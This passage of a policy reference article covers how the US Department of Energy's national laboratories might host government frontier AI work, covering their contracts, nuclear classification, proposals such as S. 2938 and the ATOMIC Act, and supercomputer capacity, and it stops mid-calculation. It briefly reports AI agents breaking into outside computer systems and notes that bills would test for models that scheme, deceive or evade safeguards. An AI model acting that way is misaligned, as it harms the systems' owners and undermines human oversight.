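# The US Department of Energy's national laboratories as hosts for government frontier AI work

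## What are the national laboratories, and who runs them?

The national laboratories of the United States Department of Energy (DOE) are 17 research institutions whose work ranges from particle physics and battery chemistry to the design of nuclear weapons. Several began in the Manhattan Project, the Second World War programme that built the atomic bomb. The government owns the sites, but universities, companies and non-profits run nearly all of them under contract and employ their staff.

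Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI now train the most capable AI systems, using their own staff and computers they own or rent. If the US government began to build, hold or test such systems itself, DOE's national laboratories would be an obvious place to do it. They have large supercomputers, long experience handling nuclear secrets and, since November 2025, a central role in the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme for AI in science. How well they would suit the task depends first on what kind of institution they are.

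### From the Manhattan Project to 17 laboratories

The Army set up Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, during the Second World War to develop the atomic bomb. Argonne, outside Chicago, descends from the University of Chicago group under Enrico Fermi that achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had already founded the Berkeley laboratory at the University of California in 1931 to house his particle accelerators. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the wartime sites in 1947 and added others, including Livermore in 1952 as a second centre for weapons design. DOE inherited the system when it was created in 1977.

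Each laboratory answers to one office within the department, known as its steward. The Office of Science, which pays for most of DOE's basic research, is the steward of ten. These range from single-purpose sites like Fermilab to broad ones like Argonne, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories. The encyclopedia article *United States Department of Energy National Laboratories* classifies three of the remaining four as energy technology laboratories and one as an environmental laboratory.

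| Group | Laboratories | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science (10) | Ames, Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Jefferson, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC | Physics, chemistry, materials, biology, computing |
| Weapons laboratories (3) | Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia | Design and upkeep of nuclear weapons, with much other research |
| Energy technology (3) | Idaho, National Energy Technology, National Laboratory of the Rockies (until late 2025 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory) | Nuclear, fossil and renewable energy |
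| Environmental (1) | Savannah River | Clean-up of nuclear sites |

The division that matters for AI is between the Office of Science laboratories and the NNSA's weapons laboratories. Office of Science laboratories run large instruments and computers that outside scientists, including foreigners, can apply to use, and they publish most of their findings. The weapons laboratories maintain the nuclear stockpile without test explosions and do the core of that work on classified networks. The division is not strict, since Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest also do classified work and the weapons laboratories also publish in open journals.

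The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) lists "roughly 40,000 DOE scientists, engineers, and technical staff" who would contribute to the mission. That is the usual figure for the laboratories' workforce, but total employment is higher because the figure leaves out administrators, guards and building trades. The laboratories also vary widely in size. The National Laboratories' *FY23 Lab at a Glance* (2025) lists the equivalent of 306 full-time employees in fiscal year 2023 at Ames, a materials laboratory in Iowa with 16 buildings on 10 acres. Each of the weapons laboratories employs many thousands.

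### The management and operating contract

Nearly all these sites operate under management and operating contracts, which grew out of two competing wartime aims. According to the Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview*, the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material, but it also wanted to keep the academic scientists and industrial firms that had made the Manhattan Project work. It therefore owned the plants and hired others to run them. Congress wrote this arrangement into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

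At Argonne, for example, the federal government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and the contractor that runs the laboratory is UChicago Argonne LLC, a company the University of Chicago set up for the purpose. DOE decides what the laboratory is for, sets the objectives of its research programmes and imposes the rules on security, safety and spending. The company appoints the managers, organises the research and maintains the buildings from day to day. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* gives this division of labour between government and a private body as the reason for the model.

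A physicist at Argonne therefore works for UChicago Argonne LLC and is not a federal civil servant. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026), a background paper for Congress, notes that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to such contractors, and that the freedom to recruit scientists was a large part of the original case for them. The arrangement also lets DOE disclaim a contractor's decisions about staff. When estimates of coming layoffs leaked during the argument over the 2026 budget, a department spokesman told Utility Dive that third-party contractors operate most of the laboratories and have discretion over personnel, and that DOE could not confirm their numbers.

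Nearly all of the laboratories' money is federal. Congress appropriates it to DOE, which reimburses each contractor's costs and pays a fee. Congress gave the department's science programmes $8.24 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Other federal agencies and private companies can pay a laboratory for work, but at some sites this work brings in little money. DOE supplied $62.79 million of the $64.04 million that Ames spent on operations in 2023. This dependence exposes a laboratory to each year's budget politics. For example, the administration's request for 2026 would have cut Pacific Northwest's funding from $829 million to $548 million.

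Every year the Office of Science grades each of its ten contractors on scientific, technological, managerial and operational performance. The grade determines the contractor's fee for the year and, under many of the contracts, whether the contractor earns an extension. The contract table in the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* shows that UChicago Argonne won an open competition in 2006 to run Argonne for five years, with up to fifteen one-year extensions for good performance. It earned all fifteen, which carried the contract to September 2026. DOE then extended the contract by five years, to 30 September 2031, without a competition.

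In addition to the yearly grade, DOE must review at least once every five years whether it still needs the laboratory and whether another source could meet the need. When a contract nears its end, the Secretary of Energy decides whether to extend it or open it to competition. The department says it prefers competition, but it also weighs the incumbent's record, the likely savings and the disruption of a change, and incumbents tend to stay. Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, has run Pacific Northwest under the same contract since the mid-1960s, and Stanford's contract for SLAC dates from 1962. Los Alamos is the best-known exception. The University of California had held the contract there since 1943, but DOE opened it to competition after a series of security and management failures, and a new consortium that included the university took over in 2006.

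For about forty years, outside reviewers have criticized the relationship between DOE and its contractors. They have made much the same recommendations each time, and the department has mostly failed to carry them out. The independence a laboratory has under its contract is therefore a poor guide to how freely it can act in practice.

Federal purchasing rules also constrain the laboratories' AI work. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are "federally funded research and development centers", a legal category for contractor-run institutions that serve one agency over the long term. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which DOE runs with its own employees. Gallo explains that such a center exists to meet a long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. It gets unusual access to government and suppliers' data, including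 proprietary data. In return, it must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

Private developers already train frontier models and sell them to the government. Anyone proposing that a laboratory train one would therefore need to name something the companies cannot do as well, such as work on nuclear weapons data. Testing and secure custody fit the rules more easily, because both depend on the access and independence that the centers are supposed to have.

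### Nuclear secrets and AI terms

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject. It covers information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The government interprets the Act to mean that new information on these subjects is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An AI system that worked out a nuclear weapon design could therefore, in principle, generate Restricted Data on a company's own servers.

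DOE has two personnel clearances of its own. The Q clearance permits access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret and requires a more thorough background investigation. The L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the lowest level, Confidential, but it also covers ordinary national security information up to Secret. Holders of either clearance still need a work-related reason to see a particular document.

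A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A scientific foundation model is a large but narrower model trained on data from one or more sciences, such as protein sequences or climate records. The laboratories build scientific foundation models, which press coverage sometimes confuses with frontier models. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, often hundreds of billions or more. A thief would want the weights because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to drop its safeguards. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend and how to detect when they do not.

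### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

DOE's current pages call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because of Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use these terms in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts, grants or presidential orders, and statutes keep the old terms.

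The new name covers whatever the law already called artificial intelligence, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that forecasts demand on the electricity grid therefore qualifies, although in writing on AI safety "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human at almost everything. The federal definition may change, since the President's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new one, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can amend the statute.

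The Department of Energy (DOE) switched terms within days. On 8 October, its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) presented 18 new awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The department had launched the Genesis Mission eleven months earlier as an artificial intelligence project. Anyone searching the department's site for its AI work has to try both terms.

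### Six degrees of state frontier AI work

A claim that the government is "doing frontier AI" at a laboratory can mean very different things. The scale below sorts these meanings by how much control the government has over a frontier model and the people who make it. The ordering is unofficial and specific to this reference, and the examples are illustrations.

1. Using a developer's model: an Argonne chemist has a commercial model write code for a simulation.
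2. Testing it for danger: weapons physicists at Livermore check whether a new model gives real help towards a nuclear device.
3. Adapting it to classified data: Los Alamos staff retrain a copy of a developer's model on Restricted Data, on a closed network.
4. Keeping its weights in government custody: DOE holds a model on its own guarded machines, and the developer cannot remove or change it without permission.
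5. Training a frontier model: a laboratory builds a general-purpose model from scratch that rivals the best commercial ones.
6. Running a national project that absorbs or directs developers: the President and Congress place the companies' researchers and computers under a single federal programme.

A programme need not pass through the degrees in order. A laboratory can test a model through the developer's ordinary online service without having access to the weights, and the government could take custody of a model that no laboratory had adapted. Some degrees also overlap. To retrain a model on Restricted Data, staff need a copy inside a classified network, which already raises some questions of custody, such as who may copy or delete the weights and whether the developer may inspect the retrained model.

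The largest gap is between having custody of a frontier model and training one. In the roles up to and including custody, a company has already made the model, and the laboratory contributes data, expertise or a secure building. To train a frontier model, a laboratory would need computing power on the scale the companies use and people who know how to run such a training effort, most of whom work for developers. Training a scientific foundation model does not count as frontier training, however large the machine, because such a model lacks the general abilities that make frontier models valuable and dangerous.

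A national project would be different because it depends on political and legal authority over private firms. The Manhattan Project is a loose precedent. The Army hired DuPont and Union Carbide to build and run government-owned plants rather than nationalising the companies, and the management and operating contract descends from those agreements. A modern version could hire AI developers to operate a government site while leaving them as companies. Most of the people building the government's AI would then still not be government employees.

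## Who has proposed putting a government frontier AI project in the laboratories, and why?

Few people have proposed putting a government frontier AI project in the national laboratories. The two best-known calls for a national AI project, both from 2024, either leave the host unspecified or favor the Pentagon. DOE and its supporters in Congress asked for money to build large models at the laboratories, but they did not propose taking over any company. Only one of the main proposals puts a national project under DOE, and it would have companies do the work under the department's supervision.

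### Proposals from 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government frontier AI project to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the essay "IV. The Project", he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at all intellectual work. He thought outright nationalisation was possible but expected a looser arrangement, which he compared to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Developers would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't name DOE or the laboratories, though his sign-off, "See you in the desert, friends",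 presumably refers to Los Alamos.

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies the project. He argues that China could steal the weights of a superintelligent system from any private company, because companies cannot match the vetting, monitoring and physical protection a government can impose. He also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of a technology with such military value, and that competing companies will be reluctant to use their lead to fix safety problems.

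Five months later, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a similar idea in its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) quotes the commission as also recommending that Congress give the executive branch money and multi-year contracting authority for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The commission called on the Pentagon, rather than DOE, to help. Its motive was competition with China, which Axios (2025) found had broad support in both parties. A freelance journalist objected in The Obsolete Newsletter, on the day the report was published, that the commission was urging a militarised race on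 "threadbare evidence".

DOE's own plan was more modest, but it specified where the work would happen. In the summer of 2024 the department launched Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have written FASST into law and authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. Under the bill, DOE would have prepared its scientific data for training, built computers for AI, developed models and adapted them to energy, science and national security. It would also have chosen laboratories to host at least eight AI centres, each with at least $30 million a year, and hired at least 500 researchers.

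The bill explicitly covered frontier AI, which it defined to include any model with more than a trillion parameters, or weights. It would have given DOE three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and national security. It would also have required DOE to assess whether AI systems could help with nuclear weapons, deceive their operators or act on their own against human intentions. The bill has since lapsed. Even if it had passed, Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

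Daniel Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, a paper for the Aspen Institute, supported FASST and gave the fullest case for DOE as an institution. Poneman was Deputy Secretary of Energy from 2009 to 2014. He thought it would be simplistic to copy the Manhattan Project, but he argued that DOE had kept the parts worth reusing, including its contracts with industry and its habits of secrecy. He added that the laboratories could help several rival companies at once without leaking one firm's secrets to another, as the Idaho laboratory does for companies with competing reactor designs. He also saw a role for DOE in supplying data centres with electricity, partly through new reactors. (He had an interest in nuclear power, having run the uranium enrichment company Centrus Energy until 2023.)

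*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) came closest to proposing a national project at DOE. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, had spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, from special forces operators to researchers at AI developers, about how such a project could work. They concluded that if a single department oversaw it, that would probably have to be DOE. They cited DOE's expertise in infrastructure, security, non-proliferation and energy, and its ability to sustain larger projects than DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, can. In a footnote they suggested that DOE could pay a consortium of federally funded research and development centers, a category that includes nearly all the laboratories, to oversee the project.

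But Harris and Harris noted that DOE has limited experience with the kind of computer that trains modern AI, and most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to supervising the project at a high level and overseeing security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Developers would build the system through a public-private partnership in a new data centre designed for security from the start, so the project would make little use of the laboratories' existing buildings and machines.

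"We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at Oak Ridge on 28 February 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He was speaking at a day-long event where laboratory scientists tried out AI developers' models on research problems. Wright spoke of winning a global race through energy production and collaboration with technology companies, but he announced no plan to train a government model or absorb a developer.

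| Proposal | Host | Degree of state frontier AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness | Left open, with Pentagon contractors as the comparison | National project |
| US-China commission | Pentagon | National project |
| FASST and the Department of Energy AI Act | DOE and at least eight laboratories | Testing, adaptation and training |
| Poneman | DOE and the laboratories | Joint work with developers, including on safety |
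| Harris and Harris | DOE as overseer | National project |
| Wright's speech | The laboratories | Use of developers' models |

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give DOE more power over developers than any other proposal. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment, and require the makers of the largest models to take part. Hawley justified the bill by saying that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI", according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

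The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. DOE would therefore struggle to keep up if better training methods produced equally dangerous models with less computing.

A developer would have to give the Secretary, on request, the system's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. Nobody could sell a covered system, offer access to it or release it openly without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

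DOE would then offer "standardized and classified testing" of the systems to gather data on how likely each is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets. It also covers scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. The programme would need red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. Each participating developer would receive a formal report of the results.

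The bill would ban deployment by companies that refuse to take part in the tests or withhold material, but it would give DOE no power to block a system that does badly. DOE would use the findings to advise Congress. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and would then update the plan every year.

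The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". DOE would study nationalisation under this clause but would gain no authority to carry it out. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill is therefore mainly about testing. It allows a limited form of custody, in which DOE could hold copies of weights while developers kept their own. It sets no rules on how DOE must guard those copies or when it must delete them, and it authorises no money. It does not mention the laboratories, but DOE would probably use them, since it does most of its technical work through them.

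The bill has made little progress. As of June 2026, the latest action listed on the legislation tracker Legisletter's page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, was the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on that committee, had become a cosponsor in March, but Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) warned that opposition from the AI industry might still stop the bill. In September, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported both the letter and the resistance to it. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, and President Trump had called the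 idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

By then the main negotiation in the Senate was over a bill that would give powers to the Commerce Department instead. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Cruz chaired the committee that both oversees the Commerce Department and is considering S. 2938. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiation had stalled.

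Other proposals would give DOE a supporting role. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft that would have a Commerce Department centre evaluate AI systems, with $100 million a year. DOE and two science agencies would share a programme of testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes a similar programme in a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would draw on the laboratories.

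The ATOMIC Act, which Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced in the House in 2026, is the nearest thing to a successor to S. 2938. It names the laboratories, and according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, DOE would use their expertise to test whether advanced systems can generate sensitive nuclear information, get around safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to cooperate. Like S. 2938, the bill would create a seven-year programme with annual reports to Congress, but it adds protection for trade secrets and covers only nuclear risks.

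Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for rules on frontier models, though it considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Cruz, quoted in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Democrats have yet to settle which committees will lead. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdiction. The choice of lead committees affects DOE's chances of gaining new powers, because committees tend to give them to the departments they oversee.

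### The argument for DOE

Those who favour DOE seldom set out their reasoning in full. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI needs very large computers, and DOE has built and run some of the fastest in the world.
2. Foreign governments will try to steal advanced models, and DOE has protected nuclear secrets for decades.
3. Some of the worst dangers of AI involve nuclear weapons, which the laboratories understand better than anyone else in the country.
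4. DOE's contracts allow companies and universities to do government work without becoming part of the government.
5. DOE has, or could get, the legal authority to control a dangerous technology.

The conclusion is that a government frontier AI project belongs at DOE and its laboratories.

DOE's record in computing comes from scientific simulation and may not carry over to frontier training. Poneman himself pointed out that DOE has developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD planned new AI chips every year. Money is another obstacle, since Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, more than thirty times DOE's yearly science budget. Comparing the machines DOE has ordered since then with those developers use for training would test these concerns.

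DOE has useful experience with keeping secrets, but it has also had security failures, notably at Los Alamos. A frontier model also needs a different kind of protection than a weapons blueprint does, because people have to keep using it. Harris and Harris describe a proposed security standard meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. It requires a completely isolated network, routine inspection of devices and verified hardware. A former Israeli cyber operative told them that meeting it would be "really hard". They also claim that a large fraction of the researchers at American developers are Chinese nationals. Chinese nationals could not normally obtain a Q clearance, so moving the work into secure DOE facilities could mean losing some of the people who know how to do it.

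The laboratories' nuclear expertise is a strong reason to test AI models there, as the ATOMIC Act's sponsors recognised. It is a much weaker reason to train models there, since knowing how a warhead works does not help anyone train a language model. Many of the dangers listed in S. 2938, such as scheming and loss of control, are not nuclear, and for those the case for the laboratories depends on how much AI safety research they do themselves.

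The contracts have historical precedents, and the agreements developers have signed with DOE since 2025 show how far companies will cooperate voluntarily. Legal authority is the weakest of the five premises. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI models in general. S. 2938 and the ATOMIC Act would each create a duty to cooperate with DOE, which suggests that the department cannot impose one now. Trump said in September 2026, according to Reuters, that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, but requisitioning a model would require a much broader power. The Genesis Mission order is better evidence of what a president can direct DOE to do without a new law.

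Even if all five premises were true, they would not show that DOE could train a frontier model, because none of them establishes that DOE has or could hire people who know how to do it. This omission is the main weakness of the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

### Is it like the Manhattan Project?

In 1942 the government could bring together most of the relevant expertise. The leading physicists worked largely in universities, no company had a business in nuclear fission, and the government was the only customer for a bomb. Poneman observes that in AI the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. To get AI experts, the government would have to hire them away from well-paid jobs, contract with their employers or compel them.

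Poneman's point does not rule out contracts like the wartime ones with DuPont and Union Carbide, but those companies had no competing weapon to sell. A developer that joined a national project would already be earning money from its product and have investors who expect a return. Harris and Harris therefore suggest that the project sell any model it can release securely and pay the profits to the original investors.

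A War on the Rocks critique of the nuclear comparison notes that states keep nuclear weapons in their own custody and go to great lengths to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by distributing models quickly and widely. A laboratory could guard a model as it guards a weapon only if the developer gave up most of its sales. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner acknowledges that private firms may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so even his government project would give private firms an unusually large role for something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction.

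Aschenbrenner used the history of the atomic bomb mainly to predict timing. After Einstein's letter of 1939, the government formed a committee that achieved little. The physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and for months American officials ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible, before starting a full-scale effort in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected AI to follow the same course, with the government becoming seriously alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and starting a project soon afterwards.

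The alarm has come roughly when predicted. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models and warnings from the heads of the companies that make them. So far the president has responded by making a voluntary accord with those companies and encouraging them to police themselves. This shows that alarm can lead to something much weaker than a government project, though it does not refute a forecast about 2027 or 2028.

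### For and against nationalisation

Some people object to government ownership of AI in any form, wherever the work is done. Adam Thierer argues this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. Both were under discussion by June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shares or profit-sharing.

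Thierer argues mainly that competition reveals which ideas work. If the government were a co-owner, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to pursue, and he expects innovation would stagnate as a result. He also sees state control of an information technology as a threat to free speech. He would prefer broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His argument applies most clearly to a single merged project, which would end the rivalry between developers. It has less force against testing at a laboratory, which would let developers keep competing. A federal shareholding would not in itself bring any work to a laboratory.

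The case for nationalisation also starts from commercial incentives. Harris and Harris argue that investors will not pay for enough security or enough work on controlling AI, because neither earns a return. They report that during a visit to a developer before March 2024, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier research. They say others were already calling for it. Most of this testimony is anonymous, and it comes from people worried enough to talk, so it cannot show how common the view is among researchers. Harris and Harris do not themselves endorse outright nationalisation.

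Aschenbrenner also argues in Situational Awareness that elections, courts and a professional military have long restrained the American government's use of power, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is not confident that a government project would handle the safety problems well, but he thinks leaving them to start-ups would be worse.

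The critique in War on the Rocks agrees that company heads have no democratic mandate, but it calls for oversight and regulation that apply to everyone involved. It also points out that a US president can order a nuclear launch alone, which makes most Americans uncomfortable. Giving a president command of a superintelligent system could therefore repeat the problem Aschenbrenner wants to solve. Harris and Harris want safeguards to stop any one person or group from using the system unchecked, and they list designing these safeguards among the unsolved problems.

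## Do the laboratories have the computing power to train a frontier model?

No laboratory has a computer that could repeat the largest AI training runs of 2025 in a reasonable time. The laboratories' biggest machines could train a model on the scale of the best models of 2023. Argonne plans a machine that could match the largest runs of 2025, but it has no firm opening date and would depend heavily on private money.

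The laboratories remain near the top in scientific computing. The TOP500 ranking (2026) lists five machines worldwide that exceed one exaflop, or 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, three of them at Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The table below lists those three and the main machines that the laboratories have added or announced since. Nearly all of these machines' computing power comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and that developers also use to train models.

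| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Power | Use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | About 45,000 AMD MI300A | 30 MW | Classified | Running |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | About 38,000 AMD MI250X | 25 MW | Open | Running |
| Aurora | Argonne | About 64,000 Intel Max | 39 MW | Open | Running |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper | 2 MW | Classified | Running |
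| Lux | Oak Ridge | Just over 4,000 AMD MI355X | — | Open, half of it for paying users | Running since November |
| Doudna | Berkeley | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | — | Open | Announced for late 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | — | Open | Announced, not running |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | — | Open | Announced, not running |
| Mission | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | — | Classified | Due 2027 |
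| Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | — | Open | Due 2028 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | — | Open | Due 2028 |

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 11.34 million cores for El Capitan, and each of its chips counts as 252 cores, which gives 45,000 chips. An earlier edition of TOP500 listed the machine at 1.742 exaflops and 58.9 billion operations a second per watt, which implies a power draw of about 30 megawatts. Aurora has 10,624 nodes, or separate computers, with six GPUs in each, according to HPCwire's *Argonne's Aurora Supercomputer Breaks Exascale Barrier* (2024).

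Announced dates are not very reliable. In October 2025 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* said that construction of Equinox would begin immediately and that the machine would arrive in 2026. Verdict reported that Argonne expected it to be working in the first half of 2026. In mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". Oak Ridge did better with Lux, which it announced in October 2025 for delivery within six months and opened to users about a year later.

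### Why a simulation machine ranks differently from an AI machine

TOP500 ranks computers by how fast they run High Performance Linpack, a test that involves solving a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Simulations of a warhead or the climate need that accuracy because a small rounding error at one step can grow over millions of later steps.

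Training a neural network tolerates more rounding error. Each step nudges the weights in roughly the right direction, and later steps correct most of the error. Developers therefore train with 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit numbers, which use less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process many more of them each second.

Modern chips can run much faster at low precision than at 64 bits. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists Lux's peak as 0.317 exaflops at 64 bits, 20 exaflops (about 63 times as much) at 8 bits for training, and 40 exaflops at 4 bits for running finished models. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* notes that Lux entered the TOP500 in fourteenth place with about a sixth of Frontier's score. For AI training, however, Lux can beat Frontier on paper with roughly a ninth as many chips, because Frontier's older chips cannot speed up by using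 8-bit numbers and the whole machine peaks at about 15 exaflops at 16 bits.

DOE had good reason to buy machines like Frontier and El Capitan. When El Capitan took first place in 2024, the analyst Addison Snell told insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024) that the department's science still depended mainly on modelling and simulation, where high precision is essential. LineShine, the Chinese machine that displaced El Capitan in June 2026, scored 2.198 exaflops on the same 64-bit test, and its rank is an equally poor guide to AI training performance.

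A separate ranking allows lower precision for most of the calculations. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier took the top three places in that ranking in TOP500's results from late 2025. However, developers seldom enter their largest machines in either ranking, so a high place doesn't show that a laboratory has more AI computing than a company.

Sellers' figures can overstate computing power. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports up to 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for Solstice and Equinox together, about 1,200 times El Capitan's Linpack score. That is 20 petaflops (2×10^16 operations a second) for each of the 110,000 chips, which a Blackwell chip reaches only with 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. At 16 bits without the shortcut, each chip reaches about 2.5 petaflops, and the two machines together would have about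 six times El Capitan's 16-bit peak.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. It comes from four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from one another, and recovering from breakdowns. Around 35% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. In 2023, Sajal Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge reported about 32% in a test of training a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs.

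For a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, such as Solstice in its original design, 100 days of training at 16 bits would give:

100,000 × (2.5×10^15) × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7.6×10^26 operations

For El Capitan, whose chips peak at about 0.98×10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, the same calculation is:

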